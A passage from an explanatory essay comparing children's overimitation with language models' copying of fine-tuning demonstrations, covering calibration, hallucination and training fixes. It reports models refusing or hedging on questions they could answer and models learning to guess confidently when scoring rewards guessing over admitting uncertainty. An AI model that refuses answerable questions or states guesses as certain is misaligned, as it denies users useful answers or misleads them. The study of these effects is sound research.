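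The ratio got worse after SFT in 112 of the 216 cases (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The researchers also compared the finished models with the same models after one epoch, which could already attempt the task. In that comparison, the ratio got worse in 110 cases, but only two of these declines were significant.

The nearly even split is less informative than it looks, because many of the gains and losses may be the same change counted twice with opposite signs. For the model BART, the ratio for average token probability rose by 0.209 on translation, while the ratio for average token entropy fell by 0.208. On mathematics, the first fell by 0.467 and the second rose by 0.467. Entropy is high when a model is unsure, so the two ratios would move in opposite directions like this if the researchers had treated high entropy as high confidence. Average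 token probability alone became a better guide to quality in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

Changes in individual answers give more direct evidence of overconfidence. Between the first epoch and the end of training, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident but less accurate on 51 percent of the questions about passages, and less confident but more accurate on 12 percent. In the paper's example, a model's answer before SFT is that lightning can strike twice in the same place, which is correct, and its confidence score is 0.39. After SFT, the answer is that lightning never does, and the score is 0.70. Average token probability tended to rise from epoch to epoch whether or not the answers improved. Scores were also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data, so some of the extra confidence may reflect familiarity with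 a type of question. Flan-T5, however, became less confident on 80 percent of its translations even as they improved.

The study did not separate known facts from unknown ones or examine how sure the answers sounded. It shows that SFT can raise a model's internal confidence without improving its answers, but not that the confidence came from a demonstrator who knew more than the model.

SFT can also improve calibration if the demonstrations include suitable statements of confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), each response contains reasoning, an answer and a stated level of confidence. The researchers trained the model on the stated confidence in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only when the answer was right. Of the variants they compared, this one had the smallest gap between stated confidence and accuracy,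 and its accuracy was close to the best. Calibration was worse when they left out the confidence statements for wrong answers, probably because the model had fewer examples of when to be unsure.

### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

A model can also output its confidence as a number. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied where these numbers come from. They mainly used OLMo models, whose training data is public. They asked each model 4,817 questions from five collections, and after each answer asked for the probability that it was correct.

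For each question, they searched the training data for ten examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They then estimated how much each example $d$ had influenced the stated confidence $c$:

$$\psi(d \mid c) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_d \rVert\, \lVert g_c \rVert}$$

Here $g_d$ is the gradient for the training example, which describes how training on it would change the model. $g_c$ is the gradient for the question, answer and stated confidence together. The result is close to 1 if training on either would change the model in nearly the same way.

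The researchers compared every content example with every confidence example and divided the number of comparisons that the content examples won by the number they lost. They also repeated the calculation without the stated probability:

| Model | Ratio of wins to losses | Comparisons won by content examples | Ratio without the stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
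| OLMo 2 7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

In the largest model, text about confidence had more influence than text about the subject in most comparisons. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They add that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial wording, but one 13-billion-parameter model is little evidence for a general effect of size.

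The last column also shows that the measure hardly changes when the stated probability is removed, so it provides little evidence about why a model gave 0.9 rather than 0.6. Xia and colleagues take the small differences as a sign that their method is robust. The search relied on shared words, so it could have missed relevant examples with different wording, and nobody retrained a model without the influential examples to see whether its confidence changed.

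SFT may not be the main source of these habits. The ratio for OLMo 2 13B was below 1 for both pretraining data (0.75) and later training data (0.80). Further training after SFT also rarely moved a model's ratio across 1. A model could therefore learn to sound sure from ordinary web text before it sees any demonstrations.

### When the demonstrator knows less

A demonstrator can also know less than the learner. Suppose a writer with no training in chemistry answers chemistry questions that a base model could answer correctly 95 percent of the time. The writer honestly says "I'm not sure" to 30 percent of them. If the writer's gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's, a model that copied this rate would say "I'm not sure" to about 28 percent of the questions despite knowing the answer ($0.30 \times 0.95$).

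The same problem affects actions. A model that is better at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will still use a calculator as often as the demonstrator did. It may also look up information it already has, or collect details and then ignore them because the demonstrator wouldn't have understood them. The same model can bluff about biographies because the biographer had an encyclopedia, and hedge about chemistry because the chemistry writer didn't have one.

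Unnecessary hedging usually does less harm than a confident falsehood, but it deprives users of useful answers and makes the model look less capable than it is. It could arise wherever the demonstrator's gaps in knowledge differ from the model's, much as it did in Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly assigned "I don't know" labels.

This problem is probably less common when a stronger model writes the demonstrations, though a stronger model may still be cautious about a subject the student knows well. Checking the demonstrations for false statements would not catch it, because "I'm not sure" was true of the demonstrator.

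### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation for false answers that doesn't depend on copying. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of guessing the botanist's birth year correctly scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Developers who choose training methods by test scores will end up favoring models that guess.

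The incentive changes if wrong answers lose points. With a penalty of $k$ points and a probability $p$ of being right, a guess is worth making only when

$$p - k(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero, guessing is worthwhile only when a model is more than 75 percent confident. Kalai and colleagues propose including such a threshold in a test's instructions so that the model can decide when to answer.

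The argument also applies to reinforcement learning. Rewards can teach a model to be calibrated if they penalize overconfidence, but a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else gives a failed attempt the same score as an honest refusal. This reward could teach a model to guess even if every demonstration it had seen perfectly matched its knowledge.

Test scores can't be the whole explanation, however, because Kang and colleagues and Becker and colleagues each changed how often a model declined to answer by changing only its fine-tuning data. The scoring argument is also better at explaining why a model answers at all than why its answer sounds certain. If a grader checks only the year, "possibly 1847" earns the same point as "1847", so the test provides no reason to drop the "possibly", whereas copying an informed writer does. Demonstrations can therefore teach the confident tone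 while rewards discourage abstention.

OpenAI's published figures for two of its 2025 models show that counting only right answers can hide a large difference in wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24 percent of the time, wrong 75 percent and abstained 1 percent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22 percent of the time, wrong 26 percent and abstained 52 percent. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy alone. If one point were subtracted for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. These figures measure how readily the models guess, but not how sure their wrong answers sounded.

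## How far the comparison between children and models holds

A child who taps a lid for no reason and a model that makes up a birth year look alike enough to suggest an argument by analogy:

1. Both learners reproduce features of a demonstration that their own evidence does not support.
2. Both do so because the demonstrator's behavior is the standard, while the knowledge behind it is hidden.
3. Learners of this kind acquire by-products along with the behavior that the demonstrator meant to teach.

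If the comparison holds, findings about one kind of learner should guide expectations about the other. For example, Lyons and colleagues warned children to leave out anything "silly and extra", with no detectable effect. A developer who accepted the comparison would therefore expect little from a prompt that told a fine-tuned model not to make things up. But only findings that depend on what children and models share carry over. Overimitation also increases with age, and it would be rash to infer from this that larger models invent more.

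### Contrary evidence and missing evidence

A child at a clear box can see that tapping does nothing to open it. Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues (2020) gave 107 children aged five and six even better evidence that some actions were useless. A human or a robot opened a puzzle box inefficiently, then efficiently, then inefficiently again, and the children took a turn after each demonstration. They copied whichever method they had just seen, so on the third turn they repeated the useless actions even though they had already opened the box without them.

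Unlike the child, the model has no evidence against what it copies. It gives 1847 a probability of 0.01 as the botanist's birth year, so in a sense it treats the year as probably wrong, but it treats 1846 and 1848 the same way. It has stored nothing that counts against 1847 in particular. It is more like a learner at an opaque box, who can't tell which steps matter and does well to copy them all. It is true that neither the child's evidence nor the model's supports what it copies, but saying only that leaves out this large difference.

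Demonstrations do sometimes contradict what a model would have said, as with the figure for dark matter in Becker and colleagues' study. But the demonstrator was right in that case, so a model should defer, whereas the child at the clear box defers despite being right. A fairer comparison would use demonstrations containing errors that the base model reliably detects, or worked solutions with steps it can identify as useless.

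### The same act or the same kind of act

Children who overimitate repeat the specific actions they saw, such as tapping a lid. Flynn and colleagues found that children also carry useless actions over from one compartment of a puzzle box to another, but these are still the actions they saw. When a model trained on the botanist's biography is asked about an obscure geologist, it again states a birth year without hedging, but it has to come up with a different year.

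The equivalent would be a child inventing a useless twist before opening an unfamiliar jar, because adults always seem to do something like that before they open things. Lyons's baseline group comes closest to a test of this. Those children had watched silly steps on familiar containers and rarely added any of their own to new objects. However, the training had taught them that such steps were silly, so this isn't a clean test.

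A child who overimitates copies a demonstration too completely, while a model that hallucinates extends one too far. The child's tap was already useless on the box where the adult demonstrated it. The writer, however, was right to state the botanist's birth year flatly, and a model that has memorized the biography will be right about it too. The false answer appears only with the geologist, where the model uses the same habit without the knowledge that justified it. Any claim about copying depends on how finely one describes the behavior, as Marin and colleagues argued about the grip on a stick, and a model does copy faithfully if the behavior is described as "states a birth year with confidence". Even under that description, the child and the model make different mistakes.

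The consequences also differ in scale. A child makes roughly as many unnecessary taps as the adult demonstrates, but a model can produce a new false claim for every obscure name a user enters.

### Slips, typos and the choice of demonstrator

Children treat the demonstrator's behavior as the standard only some of the time. Hoehl and colleagues report that children do not imitate useless actions that look accidental. If an adult knocks the lid with an elbow and says "Oops!", a child will probably not copy the knock. SFT, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce a writer's typos along with the rest of the text.

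Frequency can partly replace judgment in filtering out errors. Suppose that one demonstration in 200 misspells "received". The loss is lowest when the model gives the misspelling a probability of 0.5 percent, and a model that always writes its most probable token will never produce it. If most of the demonstrators shared the misspelling, the model would learn it. Frequency also gives no protection with the obscure facts that cause the most trouble, because a birth year that is mistyped in the only demonstration where it appears has no correct copies to offset the error.

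Children also choose whom to copy, and they adjust their copying to who is watching. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) points out that imitation learning for machines typically assumes only one possible demonstrator. An SFT dataset may have thousands, but the loss does not distinguish between them. If a careful writer and a bluffer each wrote half of the biographies, the model would learn a mixture of the two unless the prompts indicated which of them was writing.

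The best defense of the analogy here is that SFT also involves selection, though by developers rather than by the model. Developers pick the demonstrators and filter their work before training starts, and the model is then trained to match whatever remains. A child decides alone, during the lesson, whom and what to copy, and can change those decisions when the adult leaves the room.

It is easier to defend the claim that a demonstration's purpose can be hidden from both children and models, as in an example from robotics. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine robot-control models, which watched a person perform a task, or read a detailed description of the video, and then performed the task in a different scene. Performance stayed about the same when the objects were in new places or looked different. It dropped sharply when the robot had to achieve the same purpose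 with another kind of object, such as filling a cup from a tap after seeing someone use a teapot. On tasks absent from training, every model succeeded less than 13 percent of the time. This failure of emulation differs from adding useless steps, and young children are fairly good at emulation when they want the toy.

### A direct test with language models

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) explicitly tested language models for overimitation. They put a small "newcomer" model into a debate with two other models that followed a hidden rule, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message. The other models shared their reasoning on a hard exam question when the newcomer's message obeyed the rule, and otherwise answered "No response." The newcomer had 50 questions, with three rounds of debate on each, to work out the rule.

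The researchers then gave individual debaters habits that nobody enforced, such as using the made-up word "velmish". A newcomer could have told the rule from the habits by noticing that everyone followed the rule but only some debaters had each habit. But the better the newcomer's system followed the rule, the more habits it copied. Many versions copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. One wrote down that every message must contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish", although the group enforced only the lightning bolt.

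To test whether the newcomer would copy more selectively if copying had a drawback, the researchers limited it to 200 words and gave the others wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Both accuracy and rule-following dropped steeply, by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used to infer the rule. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who copy useless actions less when copying has a drawback.

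The contrast is weaker than it sounds. The newcomer learned from text in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, so the experiment is not direct evidence about SFT. In the simplest version, a second model edited the newcomer's messages under instructions to make them consistent with the patterns in earlier conversations, which comes close to asking it to copy the habits. Without this helper, the newcomer rarely picked up even the rule. In the test with a word limit, performance fell, possibly in part because long sonnets made the rule harder to find. Still, versions that compared accepted messages with rejected ones continued to copy some habits, though fewer, and their instructions don't explain this copying as easily.

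Other researchers have drawn on the same psychology without testing for overimitation. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *Rational imitation for robots*, turned infants' selective copying into a formal model and demonstrated it on two humanoid robots. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) used the "two-action task", in which half of the learners see one solution and half see another that works equally well. Over 1,000 trials, whenever its artificial agent completed a solution, it was the one demonstrated. This shows that the agent imitated, but the task could not test for overimitation because both solutions were efficient.

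### Is the tap a by-product?

The normative explanation is a problem for the claim about by-products. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) call "overimitation" a misnomer, because an action with no physical use can still be part of what the adult is doing. They cite experiments in which children and adults had to imitate someone touching a table, and copied the choice of hand more faithfully when the table was bare than when it had two dots on it. Touching the right dot seemed to be the point when there were dots, but on a bare table the movement itself seemed to be the point. On this view, a child who taps the box has learned what the adult appeared to be teaching.

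The demonstrators in these experiments also tapped on purpose, whereas the botanist's biographer never meant to teach a confident tone. So the claim about by-products hardly depends on the evidence from children. Models support it better, because they pick up list formats, stock phrases and staged second thoughts that no developer asked for.

Children also enforce what they have learned, by protesting when a puppet leaves out the useless action. After SFT on responses that all end with a summary, a model gives a low probability to a response without one. This isn't criticism, because the probability only reflects what a demonstrator would have written, and a missing comma can lower it too. The agents in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) do learn to punish each other for breaking pointless rules. The paper's hypothesis is that such rules help because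 they give agents more practice at punishing. However, those agents learned by reinforcement rather than from demonstrations, so this shows that machines can enforce silly rules but not that imitation leads them to do so.

A researcher could test for something closer to the children's protests by fine-tuning a model on answers that end with a needless summary, then asking it to grade other models' answers for correctness alone. If it marked down correct answers that lacked the summary and called the omission a mistake, it would be treating its own habit as a rule for others. The researcher would need to check the model's stated reasons as well as its marks, because a general preference for familiar text could also lower the marks.

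### Cargo cults and schoolrooms

Other cases of copying show how rarely the features in the argument occur together:

| Case | Evidence against what the learner copies | Demonstrator's reason hidden | What the learner repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child taps a clear box | Yes | Yes, though the mechanism is visible | The same action |
| Child copies every step on an opaque box | No | Yes | The same action |
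| Cult members build a wooden plane | Little at first | Yes | A version of the same thing |
| Pupil repeats a date from a lesson | No | Usually | The same claim |
| Model repeats a typo from training | Only if it knew the fact | Yes | The same claim |
| Model invents the geologist's birth year | None against that particular year | Yes | The same kind of claim |

Cargo cults copied colonists selectively, according to Hoehl and colleagues, despite their reputation for mindless copying. Members of these Melanesian movements gave up many of their own traditions and drilled with wooden bayonets, hoping to persuade their ancestors to send them goods. They had never seen how the goods were produced, and they picked out actions that had no obvious purpose but seemed to go with the goods' arrival. That is a reasonable guess about an opaque process, so the cults are a better match for copying on the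 opaque box than for copying the taps on a clear one.

Cargo cult members who built imitation planes resemble models that write "Wait" in the middle of a solution when they have nothing to reconsider. Both reproduce the form of something without the part that made it work. But the cult members wanted cargo and could notice when none came, whereas SFT trains a model to match the demonstrations, and the loss doesn't depend on whether writing "Wait" helps solve the problem.

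The analogy is harder to sustain for a pupil. A pupil who writes that the Congress of Vienna ended in 1815 because a teacher said so has done nothing wrong. A teacher's word is evidence, and a demonstration written from an encyclopedia is too, in a way. But pupils usually remember roughly what they have studied, so a pupil asked about a treaty that the class never covered can say "we haven't done that one". SFT on only confident answers gives a model no practice at saying this, even if it could tell that the treaty was unfamiliar.

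### Causal confusion

Causal confusion, a problem studied in self-driving cars and game-playing programs, is closer in form to overimitation than hallucination is. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive by behavior cloning from pictures of the road and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the model learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. An identical model that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

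A made-up example shows why the data don't expose the mistake. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, the brake light in each picture shows whether the driver was braking one picture earlier, and the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the picture where braking starts and in the one just after it stops. It is right in the other 598 of the 600 pictures taken each minute, or 99.7 percent. When the model drives by itself, the light is off at first and only braking can turn it on, so the model never brakes.

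de Haan and colleagues reproduced this in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the learner could see. In Pong, the learner with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played. They also cite driving results from another group, in which a model that could see the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that couldn't. On the road it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied a lot. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes one widespread form of this, the "copycat problem", in which a learner mostly repeats whatever the expert did a moment ago.

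A model in supervised fine-tuning closely resembles a child shown the clear box. Both have a full view of the scene, and extra information does not make their copying more selective. Horner and Whiten's children copied about as much with the clear box as with the opaque one. If Lyons is right that children come to believe the bolt matters, both learners also mistake something that merely accompanies success for a cause of it.

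But the driving model has learned the wrong cue for when to act, whereas a child who thinks the bolt matters is wrong about what the action does. The child still gets the toy despite the error, while the model's error makes the car hit the pedestrian. Causal confusion also matches only one explanation of overimitation, that children are confused about which actions are necessary, and many children who overimitate are not confused.

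Hallucination matches causal confusion less closely. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, defines causal confusion for cases where the learner sees everything the expert saw but doesn't know which parts mattered. This excludes hallucination, because the biographer's encyclopedia never appears in the prompt. A looser definition is still useful, because requests for biographies in the training data are always answered with facts that somebody looked up, so the request predicts a confident answer much as the light predicts braking. The model's familiarity with the subject would be a better cue, and Kang and colleagues' models learned to use it when the answers in their demonstrations depended on it.

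### Transmission and truth

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, compare children and language models more broadly. They distinguish passing on what others have said or done from finding out what the world is like, and count overimitation and children's early trust in testimony as the first. They argue that language models are a technology for passing things on at a huge scale, comparable to writing or libraries. Children also explore, test and revise, but nothing in a language model's training is designed for that. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model otherwise distinguishes true representations from false ones.

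To test the idea, they asked people and models how to draw a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which is associated with a compass but doesn't help, a teapot, which has a round bottom that can be traced, and a stove. On problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 percent of the time, GPT-4 76 percent and the older text-davinci-003 only 9 percent. The gap between the children and GPT-4 was smaller when they were asked which objects go together, at 88 and 83 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), adds a machine that lights up only for some blocks. Four-year-olds worked out its rules by trying things, while language models that read descriptions of the children's trials struggled, as did behavior cloning.

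These models are several generations old, and the jump from 9 to 76 percent already suggested that the gap on the tool problems would not last. The claim about training is also out of date. Yiu and colleagues themselves count reinforcement learning among the truth-seeking methods, and developers now routinely train language models on whether their programs pass tests. The claim that models can't separate what they know from what they don't isn't quite right either, given how Kang's models behaved. But the distinction does describe SFT well, and it suggests comparing SFT with children's faithful copying rather than with all the ways children learn.

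### What varied demonstrations can teach

Findings about audiences, affection for the adult and protests at puppets depend on social motives, and nobody has shown that SFT gives a model such motives, so these findings offer a developer little guidance. Findings about what a learner could have worked out from the demonstrations should carry over better. If two things always occur together in the demonstrations, copying can't show which one matters. Children who first saw a box opened efficiently, without the useless steps, mostly left those steps out. De Haan and colleagues repaired their cloned policies by deliberately breaking the pattern, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where candidate policies disagreed or by trying out different policies and keeping those that earned the most reward.

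Varied demonstrations have limits for both children and models. The children in Schleihauf and colleagues' study had seen and used both methods, but still copied the inefficient one when it came last, presumably because they wanted to join in. The newcomer in the debate kept writing "velmish" even after seeing some messages accepted and others refused.

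## Training methods that limit what is copied

To stop a model from copying claims like the botanist's birth year, a developer can remove them from the demonstrations, limit what the model learns from them, or reward the model for being right rather than for matching the demonstrator. Most experiments on these methods measure either the correct answers a model no longer gives or the answers it invents, so reducing one error is weak evidence about the other.

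### Changing the demonstrations

One way to keep demonstrations within a model's knowledge is to have the model write them. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tried this on biographies. They had Llama 2 7B write one set from memory and another using retrieved documents. The documents raised the share of true claims from 39 to 55 percent. But when the researchers fine-tuned the model on each set and asked it about other people, the model trained on the set written with documents was slightly less accurate, with 35.7 percent of its claims true compared with 37.9 percent for the model trained on the set written from memory.

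FLAME extends the idea to general instructions. For prompts that call for facts, it replaces the human response with ten answers that the base model writes after seeing five similar prompts with human responses. Other prompts, such as requests for a story, keep their human responses. With Llama 2 70B, this reduced the average number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5, while true claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. The model followed instructions about as well as before.

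Two later comparisons with smaller models found no benefit. Becker and colleagues used FLAME on Qwen 3 4B, and the share of supported claims in its biographies fell from 36.0 to 34.0 percent. This is probably because base models also make things up, and FLAME trains on their answers without checking them. A small model's demonstrations therefore contain many confident guesses, which train it to keep guessing. FLAME may have worked better on the 70B model because that model started with more knowledge.

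Becker and colleagues also tested three methods that remove claims. The filter from Wu and colleagues drops claims to whose wording the model assigns low probability. Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's answer, as FLAME does, but checks each claim against Wikipedia and builds a new response from those that pass. Recall Rewrite starts from the human response and keeps only the claims that the base model can recall.

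One Open Assistant prompt, for example, is the question of how much wood a woodchuck would chuck. The person who responded reasoned that woodchucks eat up to a pound of vegetation a day, so the answer is a pound of wood. Recall Rewrite checks the claim about their diet with Becker and colleagues' usual test, in which the base model answers five questions twice each. All ten answers contradict the claim, so GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without it. In the rewritten response, woodchucks eat "a modest amount of vegetation" and would chuck "a modest amount of wood".

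If too little is left, the rewriter replaces the response with a refusal. For example, another prompt quotes a lyric and asks which song it comes from. The human response correctly names "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model named U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so the new demonstration is a refusal.

After fine-tuning on each version of the data, the models wrote 500 biographies:

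| Training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Claim-probability filter | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite has by far the highest average score, but this score treats refusals as fully supported, and half of the model's responses were refusals. Its average for the 248 biographies it did write was

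$$\frac{500 \times 76.4 - 252 \times 100}{248} \approx 52.4$$

The same calculation gives 33.6 for standard SFT. This comparison is still biased toward Recall Rewrite, because its model skipped the hardest people. On the 248 people that both models wrote about, standard SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims (about 49 percent true), while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims (about 56 percent true). Recall Rewrite therefore improved accuracy on the same people by about 8 percentage points, rather than 20.

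Most of the refusals were well chosen, since fewer than 40 percent of standard SFT's claims were true for 224 of the 252 people. Standard SFT described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a televised talent show. But the Recall Rewrite model also refused to describe the drug Lovenox, about which standard SFT made 21 claims, all correct. The Recall Rewrite model refused 66 percent of questions about made-up concepts, compared with 44 percent for standard SFT. Its precision figures imply that it also refused about 27 percent of the matching questions that did have answers, compared with about 12 percent for standard SFT.

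For many uses, the claim-probability filter may be a better choice than Recall Rewrite. It preserved nearly all the supported claims and, judging by the percentages, cut the false ones from about 9,000 to 6,100. Recall Rewrite cut the false claims to about 2,000 but lost half of the true ones. However, the filter did not teach the model to decline, and the model trained with it refused questions about made-up concepts slightly less often than the one trained with standard SFT.

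Recall Rewrite is also laborious. Processing 3,468 demonstrations cost $43.98, a little over a cent each. At that rate, a set the size of Turing's 5.27 million would cost about $67,000, and probably much more if the responses contained long reasoning. Developers would have to repeat the process for every new base model, since each has learned different things. The rewriter also makes mistakes. It replaced a correct answer to a simple logic puzzle with a refusal, although every claim in the answer had passed.

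Wu and colleagues tried leaving the uncertain claims in place and listing them in a note at the end of each response. The answers stayed about as helpful and truthful as before. The notes identified false claims with a balanced accuracy of 50 to 55 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected by chance. Even the best possible cutoff on their uncertainty measure would have reached only about 62 percent.

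The trade-off between accuracy and coverage also appears in customer service. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes support agents trained on human operators' replies. Filtering out hallucinated content gave the lowest hallucination rate of the SFT versions but also made the agents answer less often.

### Changing how the model learns

Stopping training early requires the fewest resources of these methods. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, models began to lose old answers only after one or two epochs, so a developer can track accuracy on a set of known facts outside the training data and stop when it starts to fall. This protects old answers, but the model doesn't learn most of the new ones. Early stopping is less reliable against invented answers, because Wu and colleagues saw harm after only three epochs.

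Kaplan and colleagues also tried training only part of the network. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and appear to store many of the facts. The researchers froze one kind while training the other:

| Method | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on known facts outside training |
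|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of standard SFT | About 91% |

When only its attention layers were trained, the model learned to answer in the right format but learned almost none of the new facts, so there was little to interfere with the old ones. This method suits a developer who wants to teach only a manner of answering.

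Self-distillation is for developers who want the new facts too. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a frozen copy as the teacher. They then continued training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}})$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when teacher and student give every token the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. Ignoring a further setting that sharpens the probabilities, the total is then lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and the demonstration's. If the teacher gives 1847 a probability of 0.01, training pulls the student toward 0.505, while ordinary SFT would pull it toward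 1. A probability of 0.505 is still enough to make 1847 the model's answer.

A penalty on changes to the model's predictions reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. Penalties on changes to the parameters did not achieve this, and left accuracy on the old facts between 78 and 84 percent. Kaplan and colleagues argue that interference works through the scores of possible answers, which a penalty on predictions restrains directly. A penalty on parameters restrains harmless and harmful changes alike.

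The benefit carried over to Alpaca's general instructions. Final accuracy on known facts was 85.2 percent with self-distillation and 86.0 percent with attention-only training, compared with 79.5 percent for standard SFT. An automated judge slightly favored the self-distilled model's answers over standard SFT's, and standard SFT's over the attention-only model's.

These tests covered only facts that the model had known before. Self-distillation still rewards an unhedged answer to every unfamiliar question, so if guessing causes invented answers, there is little reason to expect self-distillation to prevent them.

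Prereq-Tune deals with guessing more directly, by teaching the model the demonstrator's knowledge before training it on the demonstrations. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) use two LoRA adapters, or sets of added parameters. They train the first on plain statements of the facts in the demonstrations, such as the botanist's year of birth, then freeze it and train the second on the demonstrations themselves. Because the model already knows the birth year, writing it is practice in reporting what it knows. Finally, they remove the first adapter and keep the second, which should have learned the skill without the facts.

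The researchers reinforced this training with invented people. One knowledge adapter might contain only the birth year of a fictitious Avery Linwood, and another only the birthplace. The skill adapter had to produce a different biography depending on which was attached, so memorizing one response would not work. To test whether it had learned to use the model's knowledge, the researchers attached new knowledge adapters with conflicting facts about people who were not in its training data. Its answers matched the facts in the attached adapter about 95 percent of the time.

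When Llama 3 8B wrote biographies of real people, 45.3 percent of its claims were true after Prereq-Tune, compared with 32.7 percent after standard SFT and 30.3 percent after FLAME. Training on the same invented biographies without the first stage lowered the share to 15.4 percent, which is good evidence that that stage matters. Prereq-Tune's biographies were shorter, but its advantage held when the researchers compared biographies of similar length. The method requires an extra round of training and a supply of invented, paraphrased biographies, and the model does not keep the new facts.

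PRISM changes the loss on individual tokens. Xu and colleagues mark the parts of each demonstration that state facts and rate how poorly supported each sentence is. On risky factual tokens they add a penalty of

$$-\alpha \log(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives the demonstrated token and $\alpha$ is larger for riskier claims. The penalty is close to zero when $p$ is 0.01 and reaches $4.6\alpha$ when $p$ is 0.99, a mirror image of the SFT loss. It applies only if the demonstrated token is already the model's first choice and would remain so at a lower probability. PRISM therefore tries to make the model less sure of a claim without making it prefer another.

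Average scores on three factual tests rose only slightly, by 0.5 points for Qwen3 4B, 2.8 for Qwen3 8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each test either gave the models relevant text to read or checked their answers against a supplied passage, so the results are weak evidence of what a model does from memory. A stronger penalty lowered the 4B model's scores on general tasks. The ratings are also not adjusted for what a particular model knows.

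A simpler option is masking, which leaves chosen tokens out of the loss altogether. PRISM includes masking, but masking alone did not improve the 4B model's results on the factual tests over ordinary SFT. Masking helped more in *Do I Really Know?* (2026), which trains models to check their own answers. Without masking, the models abstained unnecessarily more often, which the paper takes as a sign that training on hallucinated content reinforces that content.

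### Rewarding results instead of imitation

Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answer and scores the result, so the demonstrator's wording no longer matters. What the model does when it is unsure then depends on the scores. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the probability of being right is $p$, the average reward for answering is

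$$2p - 3(1 - p) = 5p - 3$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than 0.6, so answering pays only above 60 percent confidence. In another version, abstaining also cost 3 points. Answering then pays when

$$5p - 3 > -3, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0$$

A guess with any chance of being right now scores better on average than admitting ignorance. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns −1.75 on average, which is worse than 0 but better than −3.

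As the arithmetic predicts, models that lost points for abstaining guessed at random more often as questions became less familiar, while the others abstained more often. Kang and colleagues had found the same kind of default response when they relabeled unfamiliar SFT examples "I don't know", but here the model could learn which questions to decline without such labels.

Developers can adjust the confidence threshold for answering to suit the task. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer. For homework questions, it suggests deducting 1 point for a wrong answer, so a model should answer when it is more than 50 percent confident. For medical diagnosis, it suggests deducting 100 points, which raises the threshold to about 99 percent.

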